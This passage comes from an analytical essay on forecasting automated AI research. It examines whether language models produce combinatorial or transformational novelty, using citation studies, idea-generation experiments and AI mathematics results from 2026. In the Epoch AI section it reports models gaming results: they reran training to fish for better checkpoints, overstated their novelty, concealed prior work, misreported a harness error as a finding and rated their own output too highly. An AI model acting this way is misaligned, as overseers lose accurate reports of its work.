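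A few of these records can have a large effect. Suppose the true average is always 0.02, but 10% of early records lack references and so score 1. The early average will be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 0.12. If only 1% of later records lack references, the later average will be about 0.03. The index will appear to have fallen by three quarters, although the science hasn't changed.

*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), a reply to the critique by Holst and colleagues, points out that they still found a statistically significant decline for papers and patents in models they designed to correct the bias. But with millions of works, even a very small decline can be statistically significant, so this result doesn't establish how large the decline was. Disruptiveness has probably declined, but by less than the original averages implied.

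*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of the literature, includes a result closer to conceptual change. Kedrick and colleagues tracked the turnover of core concepts in 2.6 million papers in physics and the social sciences from 1965 to 2016. Turnover fell by about 16%, and papers tended to be more disruptive where turnover was higher. If the decline holds more widely, a base rate from the middle of the twentieth century would be somewhat too high for research today.

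### AI use and the breadth of research

These records mostly describe people working without much help from AI. Scientists who use AI may choose different problems, which would change how much there is to recombine.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) finds that AI use is associated with greater reach and impact for individual scientists but a narrower range of topics in their fields. Both can happen if many scientists become more productive by moving toward the same topics. One plausible reason for such a move is that AI tools work best where there is already plenty of data.

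The same study compares the breadth of 252 subfields with the average citations and disruption scores of their papers, to test whether narrowing does harm. Breadth had no obvious correlation with either measure. This is mild evidence that a field can narrow without becoming less disruptive, but comparing subfields can't show what would happen to one subfield if AI narrowed it.

*Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) helps explain how narrowing and recombination can occur together. It measures the breadth of a paper's topics separately from the breadth of the work it cites. Teams have grown and papers have become more concentrated in topic, but they still cite a wide range of work. Researchers may therefore be bringing ideas from many places to a smaller set of questions. The study also finds that papers do better in the long run when their authors have accumulated more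 depth in the subject.

These findings may not extend to automated research, because they concern people who used AI as a tool and still chose the questions. Thousands of copies of one model might converge even more strongly on the same topics, since they would share the same biases. Alternatively, their developers might assign them to topics that people neglect.

### Why these measures miss conceptual change

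Measures based on journals, patent codes and keywords depend on labels that already exist. A new concept has no label at first, so these measures can capture only the familiar things around it. By the time the concept has its own journal or code, papers that use it may look conventional.

Authors also have reasons to make new ideas look familiar. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Newton presented the laws of gravitation in the *Principia* using accepted geometry, though calculus had been important in developing them. Statistics based on what the book visibly combined would miss much of the new mathematics. The patent for recombinant DNA, which made genetic engineering practical, similarly looks like a fairly narrow combination when judged by its codes. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), an earlier version of the patent study, notes that 20 of the patent's 24 codes came from a single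 class.

The disruption index has a different weakness. Lin, Evans and Wu (2022) describe it as a measure of how a work comes to eclipse citations to the research it built on. A faster laboratory method can score high without changing any concept, and a new theory can score low if later researchers keep citing the older work alongside it.

Kaplan and Vakili (2015), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation*, came closer by looking for new vocabulary. They studied patents on fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules) and carbon nanotubes. They used a statistical method to group words that tend to occur together into topics, then identified the patents in which each new topic first appeared. Patents that combined distant or diverse knowledge received more citations, but patents that started new topics were more likely to come from narrow search within one area. Fewer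 than 1% of patents both started a topic and became highly cited, and those seemed to have the greatest influence on later inventions.

To explain the result, Kaplan and Vakili suggest that inventors need deep knowledge of a field to notice its anomalies and question its assumptions. If so, a system could be excellent at connecting distant fields and still rarely produce new concepts. However, the study covers only one area of technology, and a new cluster of words may reflect a new application or material rather than a new concept. It is therefore only rough evidence on whether experts need new concepts.

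### The range that remains

Simonton's *Scientific Creativity* cites Thagard's finding that every discovery he examined was a combination. This doesn't give a base rate for rule-changing discoveries, because it doesn't separate the combinations that changed a field's rules from those that didn't. Counts of new parts give more usable figures, about 0.2% for patents since the late nineteenth century and 13% for anti-allergic drugs. Neither figure is a strict limit, since many new parts change no rules and some rule changes use only old parts. But a forecaster who proposes a figure well above 13% for a mature field would have to argue that many ordinary-looking combinations changed its concepts.

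A timeline forecast requires the *transformational share*, which is the fraction of a research program's time, at human pace, spent on work that needs transformational novelty. This differs from *p*, the fraction of results that are transformational. If each transformational result takes *m* times as long as an ordinary one, the transformational share is *pm*/(*pm* + 1 − *p*). None of these studies measures *m*, so the last column below is only illustrative.

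| Share of results that are transformational | Share of time if they take equally long | Share of time if they take ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% |
| 13% | 13% | 60% |

This range is too wide to settle the argument for a late date, because the share of work that might have to wait for people could be anywhere from almost none to more than half.

The age of a field should influence where in the range a forecaster starts. In the first decades of the nineteenth century, almost every US patent introduced a new technology code, partly because inventors were patenting existing technologies, but also because a young field has fewer parts to recombine. For AI capabilities research, the history of its own algorithms is a better guide than patents or drugs.

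## Testing the research ideas that models propose

The argument for a late date assumes that language models produce mainly combinatorial novelty. Research proposals are convenient for testing this assumption because a model can write thousands of them and human researchers have left a long record of ideas for comparison. Researchers have tried several test designs since 2024, and the later ones correct some weaknesses of the earlier ones. None of the tests had judges apply anything like the four questions about vocabulary and rules, so a forecaster has to infer what each result implies for the assumption.

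### Blind review of proposals

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first direct comparison of research ideas from experts and from a language model. They recruited over 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to write ideas and to review both sets without knowing which came from the model. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible. The difference in novelty was statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that a gap at least that large would appear less than one time in twenty if the two sets were equally novel.

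Experts did not find the model's proposals stale. But a novelty score reflects what surprised the reviewer, and a model trained on more papers than any reviewer has read could surprise them with an idea published years ago in a neighboring field. A high score also doesn't show whether an idea combines existing concepts in an unusual way or changes the field's concepts, since both are surprising. Si and colleagues acknowledged that even experts find novelty hard to judge. They proposed a second stage in which researchers would turn the ideas into finished projects, to see whether the scores predicted how the projects turned out.

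### Finished projects and borrowed ideas

The same team reported that second stage in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). The team randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea written by an expert or a model. Each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. This erased the model's lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures.

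Some of this change is easy to explain, because reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether the method will work, while reviewers of a finished paper can see how well it worked and how carefully the researcher tested it. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because the idea stayed largely the same. Reviewers may have let a disappointing result lower their opinion of the idea, or recognized an older method once they saw the details. Either way, a proposal's novelty score poorly predicts how experts will rate the finished work.

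In *All That Glitters Is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to search for existing work that resembled 50 research documents written by models. The experts concluded that 24% of the documents paraphrased an existing method or borrowed heavily from one without crediting it. With only 50 documents, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 14% to 37%.

A close paraphrase of an existing idea isn't even combinatorially novel. Reviewers who aren't looking for an original can easily miss the copying, so ordinary novelty scores probably count some copies as new. These experiments all used models from 2024, so their exact figures are too old to use in a forecast made in late 2026. But the same sources of error remain, and newer models have been trained on more work that they could borrow from.

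### Comparing thousands of ideas

Scoring ideas one at a time also misses patterns that show up only across many ideas. A thousand proposals could each be sensible and new, yet all take the same kind of approach. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) looked for such patterns by giving models roughly the same starting point that human researchers had.

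They took 11,683 papers, about half from three leading machine-learning conferences and half from *Nature Communications*, a journal that covers the natural sciences. A language model extracted the central idea of each paper and picked out four to eight earlier papers that had probably led to it. Nine models then received the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and each proposed one new idea, consisting of a motivation and a method. Another model gave every idea, human or machine, one main label for each part:

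- The motivation label records why the work is worth doing. The seven options are a contradiction, a missing explanation, assumptions that are too narrow, a lack of evidence, separate lines of work that someone could connect, a risk of failure, and a shortage of resources.
- The method label records how the work makes its contribution. The options are synthesis of separate work, extension to broader conditions, greater reliability, formal derivation, systematic measurement, a new artifact such as a tool or material, and optimization or search.

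Human and model ideas differed most in how often they aimed to connect separate work. This aim motivated 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Synthesis was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas.

To compare the whole mix of labels, Chen and colleagues used total variation distance. It is half the sum of the differences between the two shares of each label, ignoring their signs:

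TVD = ½ Σ |*P*(*c*) − *Q*(*c*)|

Here *P*(*c*) is the share of human ideas with label *c*, and *Q*(*c*) is the model's share. Suppose there are only three motivations, and human ideas are 10% connection, 50% explanation and 40% risk, while a model's are 50%, 30% and 20%. The differences are 40, 20 and 20 points, which add up to 80, and half of that is a distance of 0.40. Matching the human mix would mean relabeling 40 of every 100 model ideas. The formula halves the sum because each relabeled idea lowers one category's share and raises another's, so it would otherwise count twice.

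On motivations, the distance between the models and people ranged from 0.348 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.521 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On methods, it ranged from 0.211 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.391 for GPT-OSS-120B. The distances on motivations add little to the figures for connection. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model, had a distance of 0.400. Connection motivated 52.2% of its ideas, about 40 points more than for people, and this excess accounts for the whole distance.

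Models did not come closer to people when they reasoned at length before answering, or when they read the full text of the earlier papers and worked from their own summaries. Chen and colleagues tested these changes on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and on Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. A third experiment used more neutral wording, because the original prompt had called the model "skilled at synthesizing ideas", which might have encouraged synthesis. The table gives the share of ideas motivated by connection, before and after each change.

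| Change | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning | 49.7% to 71.1% | 52.2% to 59.1% |
| Full papers instead of abstracts (sample of 1,000) | 45.6% to 55.1% | 48.9% to 52.1% |
| Neutral prompt | 49.7% to 44.9% | 52.2% to 54.5% |

Synthesis as a method also became more common with extended reasoning, rising from 38.7% to 52.2% for Qwen3-8B and from 22.5% to 30.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Extended reasoning seems to have made the models produce even more of the kind of idea they already produced most often.

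A further analysis reduced each idea to one sentence that left out its subject matter, then sorted the sentences by their main verb. "Integrate" was the main verb for 34.2% of the ideas from these two models and 2.35% of the human ideas. "Replace" was the main verb for 9.13% of the human ideas and 0.92% of the models' ideas, and "decouple" showed a similar difference. People more often changed one part of an existing method or separated two things that earlier work had treated together.

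### Taste and ability

These results only partly support the premise about combinatorial novelty. Connection motivated about half or more of each model's ideas, but synthesis was the main method in a minority of them. Many of the other methods, such as extending or optimizing a known technique, would normally count as exploratory. No label specifically covers changing the rules of a field. The closest is formal derivation, which includes new conceptual distinctions as well as theorems and bounds. It accounted for 1.4% of Qwen3-8B's ideas and 1.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's, but a rule change could also have received another label.

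If base rates for papers are similar to those for patents and drugs, few of the human papers are likely to have changed a field's rules either. The study therefore compares the tastes of people and models mostly within ordinary research. The comparison is still useful for forecasting, because a narrow taste could slow research that needs no new concepts.

The gap was wider in machine learning, the field that matters most for forecasts of automated AI research. There, connection motivated 14.0% of human ideas and 58.7% to 82.3% of the models' ideas. In *Nature Communications* papers, the figures were 10.2% for humans and 24.3% to 54.2% for the models.

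The comparison is unfair to the models in one respect, because published ideas have usually survived discussion, failed experiments and peer review, while each model gave its first answer to a single prompt. Researchers may also start with many vague plans to combine two methods and drop most of them before writing a paper. A fairer comparison would use people's first ideas, or let the models generate many ideas and discard the weak ones.

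The task itself also encourages connecting papers, because anyone who has to base one new idea on about six papers alone may reasonably look for something that joins them. The neutral prompt omitted the word "synthesizing" but kept this set-up. Chen and colleagues note that real researchers also draw on unwritten expertise, collaborators and long-term plans, and that interactive agents or systems that search the literature might show a smaller gap.

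The labels seem to describe how a proposal is presented more than what went into it. A researcher can draw on six papers and still describe the result as a repair to one of them. The human ideas related more evenly to the earlier papers than the models' ideas did, as measured by textual similarity. This comparison favors the human ideas, because a model had selected those earlier papers for their influence on the human work. Even so, the result fits Thagard's observation that combinations occur in discoveries of every sort.

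GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine models under test, assigned the labels. Two of the researchers checked its annotations for 150 papers, and agreement was high, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.84 for motivations and 0.81 for methods. But the checkers saw the model's labels and decided whether they were acceptable, which tends to produce more agreement than choosing labels independently. The categories were also based partly on the same 150 papers. These weaknesses could shift the percentages, but they are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 12% versus 47% or more.

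All nine models are weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the exact figures are already out of date. The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models come closer to people. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest distances on motivations. But in each of the three families with two sizes of model, the larger one was further from people: 0.521 against 0.456 for GPT-OSS, 0.417 against 0.382 for Qwen3, and 0.436 against 0.400 for DeepSeek-V4. The added capability that comes with size did not by itself broaden the ideas.

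Stronger models produced better combinations. The annotator flagged 20.6% of Qwen3-8B's ideas as superficial combinations of earlier work, but only 0.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. It also rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as slightly more specific, and less generic, than the human ideas. A combination can be precise and worth doing, but an annotator that reads only the text cannot determine whether it would work.

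A model that usually proposes syntheses may still be able to propose other kinds of ideas. Chen and colleagues asked only for one good idea, which doesn't test that ability. To test it, researchers could name an assumption that a field accepts, ask the model to drop it, and have experts judge whether the resulting ideas are worse than the model's usual ones. If the ideas were just as good, developers could correct the imbalance with better instructions. Much worse ideas would suggest that the model's ability is limited.

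### Combining unrelated things

Models that favor combination could still be bad at it. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* describes a test of this skill, called KOMBINE, on 35 models that include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each item pairs two well-known things at random and sets three tasks:

- In *association*, the model links the two things through a chain of true statements. One model got from radio to the Milky Way through the song "Vincent", Vincent van Gogh and *The Starry Night*.
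- In *analogy*, the model finds matching relations in the two things and uses them to invent something. A whale's skin hosts barnacles and a mattress cover hosts dust mites, so a vacuum cleaner for mattresses suggested a drone that grooms whales.
- In *blending*, the model finds an abstract description that fits both things and builds a third thing from it. Adam Smith and bacteria became a "market colony", in which local signals produce order without central control.

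On average, models produced valid associations 59.0% of the time, valid analogies 53.4% and valid blends 43.4%. Seventy-five people recruited online scored 22.1%, 32.9% and 12.8%. The comparison weakens Boden's 2009 expectation that combination would be the hardest kind of novelty for machines. It doesn't show that models combine ideas better than researchers do, because the participants were not scientists and skipped items counted as failures.

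Blending is the task closest to forming a new concept, and models usually failed at the step of finding a description that fitted both things. For photosynthesis and bread, Claude Fable 5.1 suggested a porous carbohydrate structure whose air pockets come from living gas exchange, which fits bread but not photosynthesis. When a model had a valid description, it developed a coherent concept 97.1% of the time. Darwin needed a similar step to move from animal breeding to natural selection.

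This suggests a weakness that could limit transformational novelty, but KOMBINE pairs ideas at random, whereas a scientist can choose which two to compare. Some of the random pairs may have little of interest in common. None was impossible, though, since at least one model found a valid blend for each pair. The success rates are rough because panels of language models did most of the judging, and even when a panel was unanimous, people agreed with it only 75% of the time.

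KOMBINE also found that about a fifth of the 2,070 invented concepts shared at least two properties with another model's invention for the same pair. The share was 37.3% for blends and 2.6% for analogies. Two models from the same company were more than twice as likely to overlap in this way as two models from different companies. Chen and colleagues similarly found that research proposals from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were closer to each other than to the human idea from the same papers. Both findings strengthen the concern that many copies of one model would converge on similar ideas.

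### Choosing ideas and carrying them out

Models could make up for proposing a narrower range of ideas by writing more proposals. "Replace" ideas were about ten times as common among people as among the two models that Chen and colleagues analyzed, so a model would need to write about ten proposals for each human one to produce as many. This would take little compute, provided the extra proposals do not repeat one another. But someone would then have to find the good ones, and tests of whole research tasks suggest that models are still weak at this.

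In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch AI gave its own work to models and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% on the grading rubric, where 100% would mean that the model could take over the task. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

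That mistake matters for new concepts because unexpected results can prompt them. A researcher has to decide whether an anomaly reveals something about the world or a fault in the experiment. A system that often gets this wrong will build theories on faulty results and may also dismiss real anomalies as faults.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports a second round of tests with six models. None of them met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people.

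Epoch's models often didn't revise their first attempts when they had the chance. This bears on the objection that Chen and colleagues used only a single prompt, since an agent's final proposal may be closer to a one-shot answer than the objection assumes. The models' preference for their own work is a more serious problem for a strategy that relies on generating many ideas. A system that generates a thousand ideas and ranks them itself could discard the few unusual ones that an expert would have kept. People could rank the ideas instead, but then their reading time would limit the pace of research.

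Epoch's tasks are a small sample from one organization, and much of its work is analysis and communication rather than laboratory science. If the two rounds are comparable, the best Claude model's score rose from 65% to 82% in about three weeks, so some of these failures will probably disappear soon. Forecasters should check whether models stop reusing old ideas as their scores rise, or improve only in other ways.

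In a third test from Epoch, models had to invent a method and make it work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time to develop a new technique for the later stages of training a model. The benchmark for success was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO in a paper that neither model had seen, and the models had no internet access. This design removes two weaknesses of proposal studies, because the score depends on measured performance and the models cannot simply recall the answer.

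Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement on the starting method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous reading, but its method slowed training. Correcting for the slowdown and excluding improvements that broke the terms of the task reduces the figure to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

The models' own reports gave a different impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. Claude Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their reports, both models also exaggerated how new their methods were and barely mentioned the earlier work behind them, although their reasoning showed that they were using it. Anyone counting novel results from automated research would need to check them against the literature, as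 Gupta and Pruthi's experts did.

Epoch also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning the source, but it fell short of the original results. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Implementing the idea was therefore an obstacle even for models that already had it.

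SDPO is only one target, and the two models that had to work without knowledge of it are no longer among the strongest. The failure is still informative because SDPO was probably a combinatorial or exploratory advance. As its name suggests, it joins self-distillation and policy optimization, two techniques that researchers already used. Even people who doubt that models can change a field's concepts usually accept that they can make advances of this sort. The models fell short in choosing, testing and implementing ideas. A forecaster who blamed the failure on an inability to form new concepts, and then added a further delay for slow execution, would count the same weakness twice.

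## Judging the novelty of mathematical results by AI

A forecaster who reads a research proposal has to guess whether the idea would work. In mathematics, a proof checker can determine whether a proof is correct, so the remaining question is what kind of novelty the result contains. The hundreds of new mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026 are the richest evidence so far on whether language models mainly recombine existing ideas.

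The verdicts below date from early December 2026 and are based on the four questions about ingredients, vocabulary, rules and new concepts. Each result is judged against what its field knew the day before the announcement. Most of the evidence is comments by experts who knew an AI system was involved and were not answering these questions, so the verdicts deserve less trust than blind judgments would.

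### Searching for examples

An early case is FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023. A language model wrote short programs that built mathematical objects, another program scored the objects, and the best programs went back into the model's prompt for the next round. One target was the cap set problem, where the goal is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each direction so that no three lie on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). In eight dimensions, where the grid has 3^8 = 6,561 points, FunSearch found a set of 512, compared with the previous record of 496. This was exploratory novelty because the definition of a cap set had fixed the space of possible solutions before the search began.

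Anthropic's Claude Fable did something similar in July 2026, when it disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was that if a map built from polynomials passes a certain test for being reversible near every point, then other polynomials reverse it everywhere. A single map that passes the test but has no such inverse refutes the conjecture. Mathematicians could check Fable's example quickly, but finding it was much harder. The blogger Alberto (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao worked through the example and thought it "highly unlikely" that brute force had found it. The model must have had some way of telling promising candidates from hopeless ones. In Wiggins's terms, that is a remarkable search technique, but it did not change the rules of the field.

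### Number theory in a geometry problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Suitably scaled square grids give many such pairs, because some distances recur in many directions. In a large grid with unit spacing, for example, a point in the middle has twelve others at distance 5, four along the axes and eight reached by steps such as 3 across and 4 up. Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 makes that distance one unit. How often a distance recurs depends on how many ways its square can be written as a sum of two squares, so the problem involved some number theory from the start. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than a grid, and that the number of pairs never exceeds *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks toward zero as *n* grows.

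In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes how his former student Lijie Chen just gave the model the problem and got back an argument of several pages. The argument uses algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the ordinary whole numbers, to build sets of *n* points with *n*^(1+ε) unit distances, where ε is about 10^−38. The factor *n*^ε only reaches 2 when *n* is about 2 to the power 10^38, which is far more points than anyone could draw. But the conjecture was about all *n*, so any fixed ε above zero refutes it. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014. The best known upper limit remains *n*^(4/3).

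This result is combinatorial because the number theory was already in the literature and a geometer could state the result in the old vocabulary. Mathematicians had to give up their belief that the conjecture was true, but a belief about an open problem is not a rule of the field. To follow the proof, geometers had to learn concepts that were new to them but that number theorists had long used.

Aaronson says people had missed the counterexample because they had spent most of their effort trying to prove Erdős right, and because hardly any discrete geometers knew enough algebraic number theory to find it. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* adds that an expert with that background who had set out to find a counterexample would probably have succeeded. If so, the model succeeded because it could draw on both subjects and lacked a specialist's reasons to work in only one.

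OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers that build on the new combination. One refutes the conjecture that, for any finite set *A* of real numbers, the number of distinct sums or the number of distinct products is always close to the square of the size of *A*. According to Aaronson, people did almost all of that work, directly inspired by the AI result. Mathematicians used the combination within weeks, which suggests that they did not have to learn a new way of thinking first.

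### The ten results of August

On August 1 OpenAI published ten results by an internal version of its Astra model. For most of the problems, there had been no progress on the main question for much more than a decade. People wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. One result was that non-sofic groups exist, which had been an open question. A group is an algebraic description of symmetries, and roughly speaking, it is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes.

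The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a detailed reaction from Henry Yuen, a computer scientist who had spent years on another of the ten problems, quantum parallel repetition. The problem concerns games in which two players who can't communicate each receive a question from a referee and win if their answers fit together. Suppose their best chance of winning one round is 90%. If they play 100 rounds at once and treat each separately, they win them all about 0.003% of the time. They might do better by coordinating their answers across rounds, especially if they share entangled quantum particles. In 2016 Yuen proved that the chance of winning every round still falls at at least a polynomial rate as the number of rounds, *n*, grows, which could be as slow as 1/*n*. The new theorem shows that it falls exponentially for all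 two-player games.

Yuen reported that the proof begins where his paper stopped and overcomes the limits of his strategy with techniques that operator theorists and functional analysts probably already know between them. That makes the proof's novelty combinatorial. But Yuen didn't understand the proof yet. He guessed that he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon and still not see why anyone would have tried this approach. OpenAI also published the model's narration of its thinking, where he found an unexplained leap at the crucial step.

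Other models could do some of this work too. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had prompted the Jacobian disproof, gave the ten problems to Claude Fable with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to five within a day. He thought only one of the five used essentially the same argument as Astra's. The other four theorems could therefore be proved in more than one way, which makes it less likely that each had required one particular missing concept. Alpöge had the advantage, though, of knowing which problems an AI system could solve.

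### The case that AI mathematics is conceptually stale

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote of the August results that Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures" (quoted by Alberto). Brown had a strong incentive to praise the model, which makes his concession more credible.

*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* sorts AI's mathematical results up to August into two types. Some were counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, like the Jacobian disproof. Others applied a known technique to a problem whose experts didn't know it or hadn't thought of using it, like the work on unit distances. None required an extensive new theory, but the essay guesses that AI will do conceptually novel mathematics "sooner rather than later".

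Some skeptics argue that AI mathematics is conceptually stale because anyone with the right background can immediately see what the model did in a proof. A mathematician who enters an unfamiliar field is usually confused for weeks or months and comes out with new ways of thinking about the subject. The skeptics say that the best human papers have this effect on everyone, including specialists, but that AI proofs do not.

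One of the spring's results departed from the usual approach to a problem but kept the field's concepts. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that an amateur, Liam Price, gave GPT-5.4 Pro a 60-year-old problem about sets of whole numbers. Everyone, including Erdős, had approached it through probability. The model took another route and produced a proof of less than a page, which experts found elegant.

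The August results fit less well. Yuen had worked on his problem for years and still couldn't explain the key step, and Tao needed a long exchange with another model to make sense of the Jacobian counterexample. Experts could check these results quickly but took longer to understand them. Even so, neither Yuen nor Tao seems to have learned a new concept from them, so the main criticism still stands.

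### Fluids and primes

In September Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, with significant help from AI, showed that for several important fluid equations, a smooth flow under a smooth outside force can reach a point in finite time where the equations no longer describe it. Tao (2026) explained the method as an extension of work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The method starts with a flow and adds small, rapidly varying ripples. The slower parts of the flow amplify the ripples exponentially until they dominate, just as the next, finer set is added. Earlier work on similar equations needed a force that was not fully smooth. The result is exploratory because it takes a known approach further than its inventors did.

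The next test came on October 6, when OpenAI released more than 370 results at once. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes the one in its title as the most important. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the accuracy of a formula that estimates how many prime numbers lie below *x*. According to the hypothesis, the formula's error is never much larger than √*x*. This is equivalent to the claim that certain zeros of a function called zeta all lie on one line, the critical line. The October proof shows that they lie at most 3/8 away from it, which limits the error to roughly *x*^(7/8). For primes below 10^80, ignoring factors that grow slowly, the error would be at most about 10^40 under the hypothesis, compared with about 10^70 under the October result.

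The proof needed no new concepts, though number theorists had long expected that any such proof would. The number theorist Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". By October 19, experts understood the proof well enough for Quanta Magazine to report this. The novelty of the most significant AI result up to that time was therefore combinatorial, and the result was important because of its consequences. Maksym Radziwiłł, whose techniques the proof also uses, thinks that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version.

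The argument for a late date assumes that some research needs transformational novelty, and the evidence for that is often an expert's feeling that existing ideas cannot solve a problem. In this case, many specialists had that feeling and were wrong. A forecaster who asks researchers how much of their field needs new concepts should expect some of them to overestimate.

A result in November supports the same conclusion. The permanent and the determinant are two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can find the determinant of a large table efficiently. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that computing the permanent takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table (VP ≠ VNP). On November 23 Anthropic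 published a proof of the conjecture, and OpenAI published another later that day.

Aaronson's first impression, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), is that the two proofs seem to compress the problem in some elaborate way and then finish by diagonalization, an old method of constructing an object that differs from every item on a list. Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, an ambitious program that Ketan Mulmuley created to attack a closely related question, which these proofs also answer. The people who built that theory may still have learned things from it that they wouldn't have learned from the shorter route.

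### A new code for unique games

The October release also contained a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a list of variables, each taking one of *k* values, with constraints on pairs of them. For each value of one variable in a pair, exactly one value of the other satisfies the constraint, as in *x* − *y* = 3 on a clock with *k* hours. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, a computer can find it easily by trying each value for one variable and using the constraints to work out the others.

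The problem seems to become very hard if the best assignment fails even a few constraints. The conjecture implies that, for large enough *k*, it is NP-hard to distinguish a collection of games in which some assignment satisfies 99% of the constraints from one in which no assignment satisfies more than 1%, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, if the conjecture is true, even slightly beating a standard approximation method is NP-hard for many practical optimization problems.

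Proofs of this sort often write each variable's value as a long, redundant string, called a code, so that a test can detect false strings by reading only a few symbols. The usual "long code" turns one of *k* values into 2^*k* bits, or about a million bits when *k* is 20. A noise test checks that the bits agree at two positions, one a slightly scrambled version of the other. These proofs depend heavily on finding a code with the right properties.

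Aaronson published messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for many years. Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", which she called "alien craziness". The code uses a recursive construction and is neither the long code nor the later "short code".

This result is the best candidate for transformational novelty among those that experts had examined by early December. The literature lacked an important ingredient, and nobody could explain the proof without first defining the new code. But many long proofs define a new object. Complexity theorists already had the general concepts of a code and a noise test, so the new code can be seen as a new member of a known class, much like a new functional group in a drug. To count as transformational, it would have to change what theorists think a code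 can do.

Moshkovitz complained that the paper relies on earlier work "despite impossibility results" and doesn't explain why that is allowed. Such results show that certain methods cannot work. The new proof can't contradict them, but it may get around them by dropping an assumption that experts had thought unavoidable. If so, the answer to whether the proof drops a rule would change from "unclear" to "yes". Nobody had published an explanation detailed enough to settle this.

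### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis and of a generalization. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, reports that by the next day the organizations responsible for Lean had confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly and proves it.

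*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps:

1. Arithmetic supplies an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes. The limit holds at every point of long stretches of the number line, each running from some *Y* to *Y*^(3/2), and such stretches occur arbitrarily far out.
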